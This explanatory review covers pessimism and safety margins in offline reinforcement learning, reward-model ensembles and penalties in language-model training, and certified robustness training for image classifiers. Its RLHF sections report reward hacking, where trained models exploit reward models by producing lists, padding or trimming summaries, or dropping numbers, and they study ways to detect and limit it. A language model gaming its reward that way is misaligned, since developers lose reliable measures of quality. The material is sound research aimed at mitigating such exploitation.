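Pessimism nearly always rejects C, which is a mistake if C is the best action. The neutral rule has the smallest worst-case loss here, but minimax results of this kind usually ignore constant factors, so they would not distinguish 0.16 from 0.48. The case for pessimism therefore depends on why an action is rare. Pessimism is sensible if doctors seldom prescribe a drug because it works badly, but it may rule out the best treatment if they seldom prescribe the drug because it is new.

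*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) proposes an alternative called NEUBAY. It trains 100 models of the environment and treats each as a possible version of reality. The policy maximizes its average reward across them, with no penalty for uncertainty. It also uses the history of what has happened so far, so after deployment it can identify the most accurate models and adapt.

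In a small example, the log covers only one of two actions, and that action pays off half the time. With a large enough penalty, a policy never tries the other action. The Bayesian policy tries it briefly, then keeps whichever action seems better. If the unknown action pays off 90% of the time, refusing to try it for 100 rounds loses 40 payoffs on average. If it pays off 10% of the time, trying it ten times loses only four on average. But the Bayesian policy experiments during the audit, which may be unacceptable when patients are involved. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

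Removing the penalty brings back inflated predictions, which NEUBAY limits by using much longer imagined rollouts. After H imagined steps, the target consists of H predicted rewards plus the network's estimate of all later rewards, discounted by γ^H. With a discount of 1% per step, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256. In long rollouts, most of the target therefore comes from the models, so inflation in the network's estimate matters less.

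The models' own errors can also accumulate, so NEUBAY ends an imagined rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the log. A stricter cutoff makes the method rely on the inflated estimate sooner, even though it seems more cautious. Stopping at the 99th percentile of disagreement in the log lowered the average score on 12 D4RL datasets from 80.1 to 45.1, and stopping at the 90th lowered it to 22.5.

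The table compares NEUBAY with three pessimistic methods on those datasets. VIPO has the highest average of all the methods Ni and colleagues list. "Replay" data come from the training history of a medium policy.

| Dataset | CQL | MOPO | VIPO | NEUBAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random | 31.3 | 38.5 | 42.5 | 37.0 |
| Hopper, random | 5.3 | 31.7 | 33.4 | 24.5 |
| Walker, random | 5.4 | 7.4 | 20.0 | 34.1 |
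| Half-cheetah, replay | 45.3 | 72.1 | 77.2 | 72.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 86.3 | 103.5 | 109.6 | 110.6 |
| Walker, replay | 76.8 | 85.6 | 98.4 | 99.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 46.9 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 78.6 |
| Hopper, medium | 61.9 | 62.8 | 107.7 | 54.2 |
| Walker, medium | 79.5 | 84.1 | 93.1 | 106.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 95.0 | 90.8 | 110.0 | 109.5 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 96.9 | 81.6 | 113.2 | 114.8 |
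| Walker, medium and expert | 109.1 | 112.9 | 117.7 | 120.7 |
| Average | 61.6 | 70.3 | 83.6 | 80.1 |

NEUBAY beats VIPO on six of the 12 datasets, and its average is lower only because of one failure, on the medium hopper data. Without that dataset, it would lead by 82.5 to 81.4. It does worse on other benchmarks, averaging 28.8 on a set of ant-robot mazes, compared with 64.9 for the best pessimistic method that also learns a model.

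NEUBAY's results across the 33 datasets depended on the quality and variety of the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality data and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality data covering a moderate range of behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data covering a narrow range. Pessimism therefore seems most useful when the logged behaviour is decent but narrow, because a policy that stays close to it will do reasonably well and one that strays has little data to guide it.

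### How large the penalty should be

Ni and colleagues also added a MOPO-style penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight, λ. They scaled λ so that a value of 1 subtracts one unit of reward for an action with average uncertainty.

| λ | 12 D4RL datasets | 9 NeoRL datasets | 4 ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
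| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

On the D4RL datasets, small penalties made little difference on average and large ones led to much lower scores. But penalties helped a lot on some datasets, raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on the medium hopper data and from 20.8 to 35.9 on human demonstrations with the robot hand and pen. Each dataset needed a different λ. Heavy penalties hurt performance on six of eight low-quality datasets but had little effect on the mixtures of medium and expert data, as one would expect if such penalties push the policy toward imitating the data.

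*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Too much conservatism limited improvement in a simulated running task, but the level of conservatism mattered much less in a simpler navigation task.

Researchers usually choose the coefficient by running the trained policies in the real test environment, which for these benchmarks is a simulator. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings this way for each dataset and note that this is common practice, including for the methods they compared it with. Published scores therefore come from policies tuned through many runs of the audit, which is the same problem as retesting a Seldonian model on the same data. A hospital could not do this without trying each candidate policy on patients, which offline learning was supposed to avoid.

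The best coefficient may also change after deployment. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* reports that the most pessimistic policy did best when the task matched the logged data, while the most optimistic did best when the dynamics and rewards had changed. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings. The proposed method trains a range of policies offline and chooses among them during deployment, which again requires real trials.

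A formula can supply the coefficient if the uncertainty estimate is accurate. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) scores each action by its estimated value minus κ standard deviations. With κ = 3, there is a 99.87% probability that any one action's true expected value is above its score. According to the paper, this holds for a fixed action, not for whichever action an optimizer picks. Among 1,000 actions with independent errors, there is a 74% chance that at least one has a true value below its score.

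With a coefficient of 3, differences in the uncertainty penalty can also outweigh any difference in expected reward. At one recorded moment during a start-up, the paper's penalty ranged from 32 to 1,411 across the possible actions, while the estimated value varied by only 247.

*UNIQ* (2026) avoids online trials by choosing its coefficient for each task from held-out parts of the log. A cruder safeguard is to estimate how well the log covers the new policy's behaviour before deciding whether to deploy it. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends this check, and collecting more data if coverage is poor. As with a Seldonian algorithm, the user may get no new policy.

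### Varying the penalty with uncertainty

Several papers from 2026 replace a single coefficient with one that depends on the state or action. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL under Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhou, Luo and Huang, 2026) does this for CQL. A separate network gives each action a familiarity score M between 0 and 1, and in the simplest version the coefficient is (1 − M) × α₀, where α₀ is the maximum. An action with a score of 0.9 gets a tenth of the maximum penalty. Most scores were so high that the penalty became too weak, so the paper uses a nonlinear formula instead.

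The average score rose from 79.1 to 91.4 on nine D4RL movement datasets and from 49.0 to 75.8 on six ant mazes. Part of the gain came from the extra information in 90,000 queries about which of two actions was better, which Zhou and colleagues answered using a stronger policy trained partly through real interaction.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error while trying to limit harm. These agents use a *critic*, a network that predicts future harm. Earlier methods inflated its predictions everywhere, which could give the policy little information about which actions were safer. The paper's method inflates them more where the critic is uncertain and doubles the inflation where predicted harm is above average.

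Compared with uniform exaggeration, this reduced average harm on five of six tasks and raised average reward on four. In one driving task, reward rose from 6.45 to 7.69 and harm fell from 6.49 to 6.32. In a robot-arm task, reward rose from −1.53 to 3.92 and harm fell from 3.91 to 3.20. Results varied widely between runs, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Average harm was still above the limit on four of the six tasks, by 1% on one and by a factor of two on another.

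## Reward-model ensembles and penalties in language-model training

Chatbot training has the same weakness as learning from a log, because it pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly, including kinds of answers that nobody ranked. Developers have mainly tried two margins. One penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point, and the other lowers an answer's score when several reward models score it differently.

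### How the true score rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when training optimizes too strongly against a reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and check the result against the gold model as often as they liked.

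The simplest way to optimize is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the system from its starting point, the researchers used relative entropy, which machine-learning researchers usually call the *KL divergence*. For best-of-n sampling it is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

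With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The researchers chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which takes about 150 samples. The table assumes for simplicity that the proxy score equals d. In the experiments, the proxy score also kept rising, though not perfectly linearly.

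| Samples (n) | d | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Adding a margin here can make the model fail the audit. If the audit requires a true score of 0.9, the model passes with any n from 17 to about 2,800. But if the designer adds a margin by requiring a proxy score of 3, the true score is 0.75 and the model fails.

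Independent, normally distributed errors would not make the true score fall, so the proxies' errors must have been worse. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance from its starting point.

### What a KL penalty changes

Reinforcement learning can move a language model much further than best-of-n sampling, so developers usually add a penalty. The model maximizes

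reward − w × log(probability of the answer now / probability at the start)

where w is the weight of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the penalty is w times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that changing the penalty weight w, even to zero, made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given distance. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, so it could prevent the decline in gold score but could not raise the peak. It did raise the proxy score at each distance, so the proxy overstated the gold score by more. The researchers warn that these results may depend on their training settings.

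A designer who relies on this margin has to know roughly where the peak is, but the proxy score doesn't show it. If w is too small, the true score falls, and if w is too large, the model misses improvements. The penalty is also the same size for a useful change as for one that exploits an error.

### Penalizing disagreement among reward models

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

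- the mean
- the score of the worst member, meaning the lowest score
- the mean − λ × the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, and all give answer B a score of 1.5. A has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5. But B ranks higher under both cautious rules, because A's lowest score is −2 and its variance is 4, which reduces its penalized score to 0 when λ = 0.5.

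Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five smaller models. The models in each ensemble shared training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under either cautious rule, even with 12,500 samples, but it did decline under the plain mean when the labels were noisy.

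Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (w = 0.01) eliminated it with no noticeable loss in the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as large (w = 0.2), which significantly reduced performance. The ensemble's main benefit in this experiment was therefore that a much weaker KL penalty was enough.

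Coste and colleagues chose λ, the weight on the variance penalty, by trial and error, and most reasonable values worked. Four or five reward models in the ensemble were enough. With noisy labels, disagreement among the models grew about 2.5-fold when training used their mean score, but only about 20% when it also penalized the variance. Training against the mean evidently produced answers that only some of the models overrated.

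### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. To test whether more varied ensembles would help, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds at each of three sizes. They then made five reward models from each language model for every task, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

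On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more, and each overrated the answers that the other scored highest. An ensemble whose members differ only in the final stage of training therefore produces a smaller penalty for disagreement.

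The extra variety improved results. The largest of these reward models were used to select among summaries of Reddit posts, and a still larger reward model compared the selected summaries with the starting model's. It preferred the selected summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble that did not. These ensembles used the plain mean. Subtracting the standard deviation made little difference, although it helped slightly with smaller reward models.

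Some exploits persisted with every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer mistakes. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so the scores did not reveal the problem.

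Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers unlike anything in the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model toward such answers, where all the reward models may extend the same pattern too far. Measured exploitation was higher when the judge was a separate language model that had not been trained on these preferences than when it was the larger reward model, which had been trained on the same data as the ensemble.

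### Why disagreement misses shared errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error a disagreement penalty can detect. Suppose the score from ensemble member j is

score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all members share, and uⱼ is that member's own error. The ensemble's mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the members' own errors. Subtracting it from the member's score leaves

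score − mean = uⱼ − ū

The shared error has cancelled out, so it has no effect on the members' disagreement.

Let σ² be the variance of each member's total error, and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two members. The shared error then has variance ρσ² and each member's own error has variance (1 − ρ)σ². With J members,

average disagreement = (1 − ρ)σ² × (J − 1)/J

variance of the mean's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

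The two add up to σ², so any error that does not show up as disagreement remains in the mean. In a large ensemble, disagreement reveals a fraction 1 − ρ of each member's error variance. At ρ = 0.9, it reveals 10% and misses the other 90%. With five members, it reveals slightly less:

| Correlation (ρ) | Disagreement | Error left in the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% of σ² | 20% of σ² |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
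| 0.9 | 8% | 92% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

A larger multiplier does not correct errors that all the models share. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 1 and all five models overrate it by 2, so each gives it a 3. Answer B has a true quality of 2 and receives scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, with a variance of 0.4. At λ = 0.5, A beats B by 3 to 1.8. At λ = 5, A still scores 3 while B falls to 0, so the stronger penalty widens the worse answer's lead. A designer who knew that ρ was 0.9 could raise λ until the average penalty was as large as the average error, but the penalty would still fall on answers the models disagree about rather than those they all overrate.

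A designer also cannot estimate the shared error by studying the scores. Five scores of 3 fit a quality of 3 with no error and a quality of 1 with a shared error of 2 equally well. Afrin and Shihab prove that this problem holds in general, so estimating the shared error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a partial check, which counts contradictions that several models share. The count gives a lower bound on the shared error without any labels, but it misses errors that are consistent with one another.

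Adding more reward models has the same limitation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the models in an ensemble share a bias, training moves toward the policy that scores highest on their biased average.

### How much error real ensembles share

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced the error variance only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. By the formulas above, that implies an average correlation of about 0.56. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers used another reward model to measure quality, and any noise in that measure can't be distinguished from an error that the whole ensemble shares. But it may be higher for the answers that matter most, because an optimizer that avoids disagreement is left with mainly shared errors to exploit.

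The correlation affects how large a margin should be. If the errors average zero and are roughly normal, the selected answer's score overstates its quality on average by at most

√(2v × log K)

where v is the variance of the mean's error and K is the number of answers searched. For 150 answers and σ = 1, the limit is 3.2 for a single reward model and 1.4 for five independent ones. For five with a correlation of 0.9, it is 3.0, so the ensemble has barely reduced the necessary margin.

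Afrin and Shihab also compared rules for combining scores on grade-school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models chose among them. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the best single reward model for 9, and the two cautious rules, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty, for 13 each. Together, the five models did better than the average single model by 2.8 percentage points. The cautious rules' lead of one problem is no evidence that they improve on the mean. However, the language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

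Measuring v well enough to guarantee a limit takes a lot of data. The researchers calculated a guaranteed version of the bound from 80 pairs of answers, but it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Choosing the penalty from a distribution of rewards

A *distributional reward model* gives a range of possible rewards and their probabilities instead of a single score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from such a distribution:

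cautious reward = −w × log(average of e^(−r/w))

Here r is a possible reward, and w is the weight of the KL penalty. The formula gives the mean reward when w is very large and the lowest possible reward when w is close to zero. If the rewards are normally distributed, it gives the mean minus variance/(2w), so the variance penalty's λ equals 1/(2w) and no longer has to be picked by hand.

The normal approximation can go badly wrong when w is small. For the five scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, the results are:

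| w | Full formula | Mean − variance/(2w) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| 1 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −18 |

No member gave a score below −2, so the members' scores don't support a score of −18. Developers use small values of w. In one of Coste and colleagues' experiments, w was 0.01 and λ was 0.1, whereas the formula would set λ at 50. An estimate of the variance from five members also has a typical error of about 71%. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors acknowledge that they gave the two uses of w the same value only for simplicity.

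Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, tested another way to combine the two margins. They multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its reward, so the language model had to stay closer to its starting point where the reward models disagreed more.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 80 times with this penalty and 80 times with an ordinary one, using the average score of ten reward models. A larger reward model served as the true reward. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of runs ended below the starting model, compared with 5% with the new one. The pass rate for an audit that requires the trained model to beat its starting point would therefore be 95% instead of 71%. The margin did not significantly change the average true reward, which was 0.34 with the new penalty and 0.31 with the ordinary one.

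The risk also fell in six other comparisons, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. In those, a language model gave each answer a range of plausible scores, training used a reward drawn at random from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. This setup made the errors independent, which is the case where this kind of penalty works best. The new penalty may also have been stronger overall. An answer with a range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so the published formula would make its penalty 33 times the ordinary one. Some of the benefit may have come from keeping the trained model closer to the starting model.

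Another approach is to prevent the reward model from learning misleading patterns. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each reward from a small number of non-negative factors and estimate its uncertainty. This is meant to keep features such as length and style from influencing the score. They report substantially less overoptimization than with standard reward models. If it works, this method can remove an error that every member of an ensemble would have shared, which a disagreement penalty cannot do.

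### Penalizing unusual answers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) bases its margin on how unusual an answer is rather than on disagreement between reward models. Its reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. InfoRM is trained to make these numbers predict people's preferences, with a penalty for any other information they retain about the answer.

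The researchers then subtract from the reward a multiple of the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a new answer's summary is from the average for the starting model's answers, relative to the normal spread in each direction. If two uncorrelated numbers in the summary normally vary by 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. On four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently had large distances.

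The table shows the effect of the penalty alone for three of the language models. Each entry gives the percentages of comparisons, judged by GPT-4, that the model trained with the distance penalty won and lost. The rest were ties. Both models in each comparison used the InfoRM reward model.

| Language model | Helpfulness, against no penalty | Harmlessness, against no penalty | Helpfulness, against a KL penalty | Harmlessness, against a KL penalty |
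|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2–24.2 | 39.2–16.3 | 57.0–13.0 | 30.0–24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5–19.4 | 42.0–20.3 | 50.7–15.9 | 33.3–27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5–28.1 | 34.8–19.6 | 51.2–17.0 | 31.6–27.5 |

The distance penalty improved harmlessness without reducing helpfulness. It beat the KL penalty mostly on helpfulness, which suggests the KL penalty had blocked useful changes. InfoRM with the distance penalty also beat standard ensembles. For example, on helpfulness with Llama2-7B, it won 45.5% of comparisons against the worst-member rule and lost 16.7%. However, GPT-4 both identified the exploits and chose the winners, so both checks could have missed an exploit that GPT-4 rates highly.

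A distance penalty can also miss an exploit in which each answer is ordinary. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, 8% of the preference data were lists, so a single list would probably not look unusual. Half of all answers had become lists, though, and a penalty computed on one answer at a time cannot detect that. Miao and colleagues also propose stopping training when the share of answers that are statistical outliers rises, but this too depends on individual answers looking unusual.

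### Pessimism without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a method called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research found the same rise and fall in quality with such methods.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, add a worst-member rule to DPO. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a separate language model on each. An answer's final probability is based on the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Leaving out some correction terms, it works like this:

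| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average probability, but B is the only one that all three models consider fairly likely.

In the experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped considerably, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best points in training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while two other cautious versions of DPO won 70.7% and 69.7%. On a Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Picking the best point for each method makes all these figures somewhat optimistic. The margin makes PEPO slower than DPO at generating answers, because several models have to evaluate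 each one.

The number of models controls the size of the margin. Too few models give little protection, but each additional model leaves less data for the others. Three models worked well for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, where using more than two lowered the win rate. The theoretical formula gives a much larger number, such as 43 models for 100 possible prompts, ten possible answers to each and a 5% chance of failure.

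Like the guarantee for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, PEPO's guarantee requires the data to cover the answers a good policy would give, but not every possible answer. It also assumes the preference labels reflect true quality apart from random variation. Splitting the data gives each model different sampling errors. But if the people who ranked the answers tended to prefer longer ones regardless of quality, every part of the data will contain that bias, and all the models can learn it.

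## Neural networks trained to pass a formal verifier

Researchers who train image classifiers to pass a formal verifier can use a proxy that never overrates the classifier, unlike a reward model, which overrates some answers and can therefore be exploited in training. The proxy often underrates the classifier, so training on it is stricter than the audit even when both nominally set the same requirement. This extra strictness acts as a margin, which some researchers have increased and others have partly removed, with better results.

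### What the verifier proves

Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a different answer. Developers can search for such changes with an algorithm called an attack, but an attack that finds nothing is weak evidence that none exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a handwritten eight. A standard attack made ten attempts of 200 steps each without changing the network's answer. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network answer "two".

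A formal verifier usually tries to prove that an image classifier gives the correct answer whenever no pixel value has changed by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The proof covers every change within that limit, whereas the statistical checks on learned controllers sample a limited number of runs.

The verifier examines one test image at a time. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images for which the classifier is correct and the proof succeeds. Some verifiers can reach an answer for any image given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers therefore set a limit, often 1,000 seconds per image, and count unfinished proofs as failures, which means the audit can reject a robust classifier, although it can't accept a fragile one.

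A network trained on attacks can still be hard to verify. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) describes a network trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, it correctly classified 88.67% of unaltered images and 72.41% under strong attacks. The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, so the researchers put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. *Certified training* aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can also prove.

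### Interval bounds and the margin they create

The most successful certified training methods rely on *interval bound propagation*, or IBP. It starts with the range of each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. It then compares the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for each other class. Training improves this worst case, often along with ordinary accuracy.

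The ranges are too wide because IBP doesn't track how the numbers depend on one another. Suppose a network makes two copies of a pixel x and later subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0. But if x is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, IBP uses only the fact that each copy lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It gets a minimum of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and a maximum of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a range 4ε wide.

If the correct class leads by 0.15 + x − x, the real lead is always 0.15, so an exact verifier would certify the image. But IBP's lower bound on the lead is −0.05, so training counts the image as a failure. To satisfy IBP, the network has to raise its lead above 0.2 or shrink the weights on the two copies of x. This extra requirement is a margin whose size nobody chose.

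The excess can build up with depth. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja et al., 2019) illustrates this with a square that each layer rotates by 45 degrees. IBP encloses each rotated shape in an upright box √2 times as wide as the last. After eight layers the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times too wide.

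Training can reduce the excess by changing the network. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines *tightness* as the width of the exact range divided by the width of IBP's range. It proves that in a two-layer linear network, IBP's ranges are exact only if all the routes from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction. Under that condition, the designer of a network with ten inputs and ten outputs can freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 overall effects of an input on an output. IBP training brings networks close to this condition, which makes proofs easy but restricts what the networks can compute.

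The networks that Gowal and colleagues trained show this effect. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, IBP alone failed to certify 8.21% of test images, and a far more precise solver failed on 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where IBP failed on 55.88% and the solver on 49.98%.

IBP usually beats training methods that use more accurate bounds. Mao and colleagues cite the explanation that more accurate bounds make the training problem harder to solve. IBP training can also fail if ε rises too quickly. Gowal and colleagues had to raise ε gradually from zero, because otherwise their networks never got beyond 11.35% accuracy on MNIST. When Morawiecki and colleagues raised ε 2.5 times faster than the original schedule, training failed to converge until they also penalized wide ranges in every layer. A network may therefore be unable to learn if the requirement is strict from the start, even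 if it could eventually meet that requirement.

### Training with a larger ε than the test

Gowal and colleagues added a margin by training with a larger ε than the one used in the test. On MNIST, they trained networks of three sizes at ε = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then tested each network over a range of ε values. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy at each test ε. The ratio of training ε to test ε serves as the inflation factor k.

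| Test ε | Best training ε | Ratio | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 97.77% | 98.94% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 95.52% | 98.34% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 91.95% | 98.34% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 85.12% | 98.34% |

The ratio decreases down the table partly because 0.4 was the largest training ε tried, and it could not have been much higher. At ε = 0.5, every pixel can reach a value of 0.5, so any image can become the same uniform grey. A classifier can give that grey image only one answer, so it cannot satisfy a training ε of 0.5 for more than one class. For a test at ε = 0.3, k therefore has to stay below 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67.

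A second margin helps even though IBP is already stricter than the audit at the same ε, because IBP's strictness applies to the training images and the audit uses new ones. A network can learn to keep its answers stable around the training images and do less well around others. Gowal and colleagues say that a larger training ε produces robustness that generalizes better. The margin reduced accuracy only slightly on this task, which is easy enough that an ordinary network reached 99.35%.

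Their appendix gives a training ε 10% above the target for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), but their results table lists the two values as equal. They report no formula for the 10% margin or the MNIST ratios. They chose the MNIST pairs based on results on the test images, so the certified accuracies are slightly optimistic.

### Training on smaller boxes

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, went in the other direction. Their method, SABR, applies IBP to only a small part of the region that the verifier will check:

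1. An attack searches the whole region for the change that does the most damage.
2. The method draws a small box around that point, with a radius of λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
3. If the box sticks out of the region, the method moves it back inside.
4. IBP computes the worst case within the box, and training improves it.

This is ordinary IBP training when λ = 1 and becomes training on attacks as λ approaches 0. With ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.1, each pixel in the box varies by 0.2/255 in either direction instead of 2/255.

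Shrinking the boxes reduces IBP's excess more than proportionally. Most networks contain layers that replace negative numbers with zero. Müller and colleagues proved that the average width of a box leaving such a layer grows more than proportionally with its width on entry, so halving the entry width more than halves the average exit width. The proof assumes that more of the inputs are negative than positive, which they observed in trained networks.

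SABR lacks the one-sided error that made IBP safe to optimize, because a worse change may exist outside the small box. A network can therefore do well in training and still be fragile. The audit catches this because it checks the whole region, so looser training does not weaken the guarantee, just as with a Seldonian algorithm.

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues retuned the main methods and compared them on CIFAR-10. The table includes MTL-IBP, a later method that trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the IBP loss.

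| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 88.67% | about 0 | 78.71% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |

At 2/255, SABR beats IBP by 10 points in ordinary accuracy and nearly 8 in certified accuracy. IBP's built-in margin was evidently much too large there, since reducing it improved both. At 8/255, SABR still beats IBP by 4 points in ordinary accuracy, but by only 6 images out of 10,000 in certified accuracy. An ordinary network classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so every method that passes the audit loses a lot of accuracy.

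Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of a trained network depends mainly on the size of the boxes used in training, and much less on the designer's target ε, which helps explain why box size matters so much. Small boxes leave a network looser and more accurate. Proofs can still succeed despite some looseness when the region is small, but over a larger region the looseness is greater and proofs fail.

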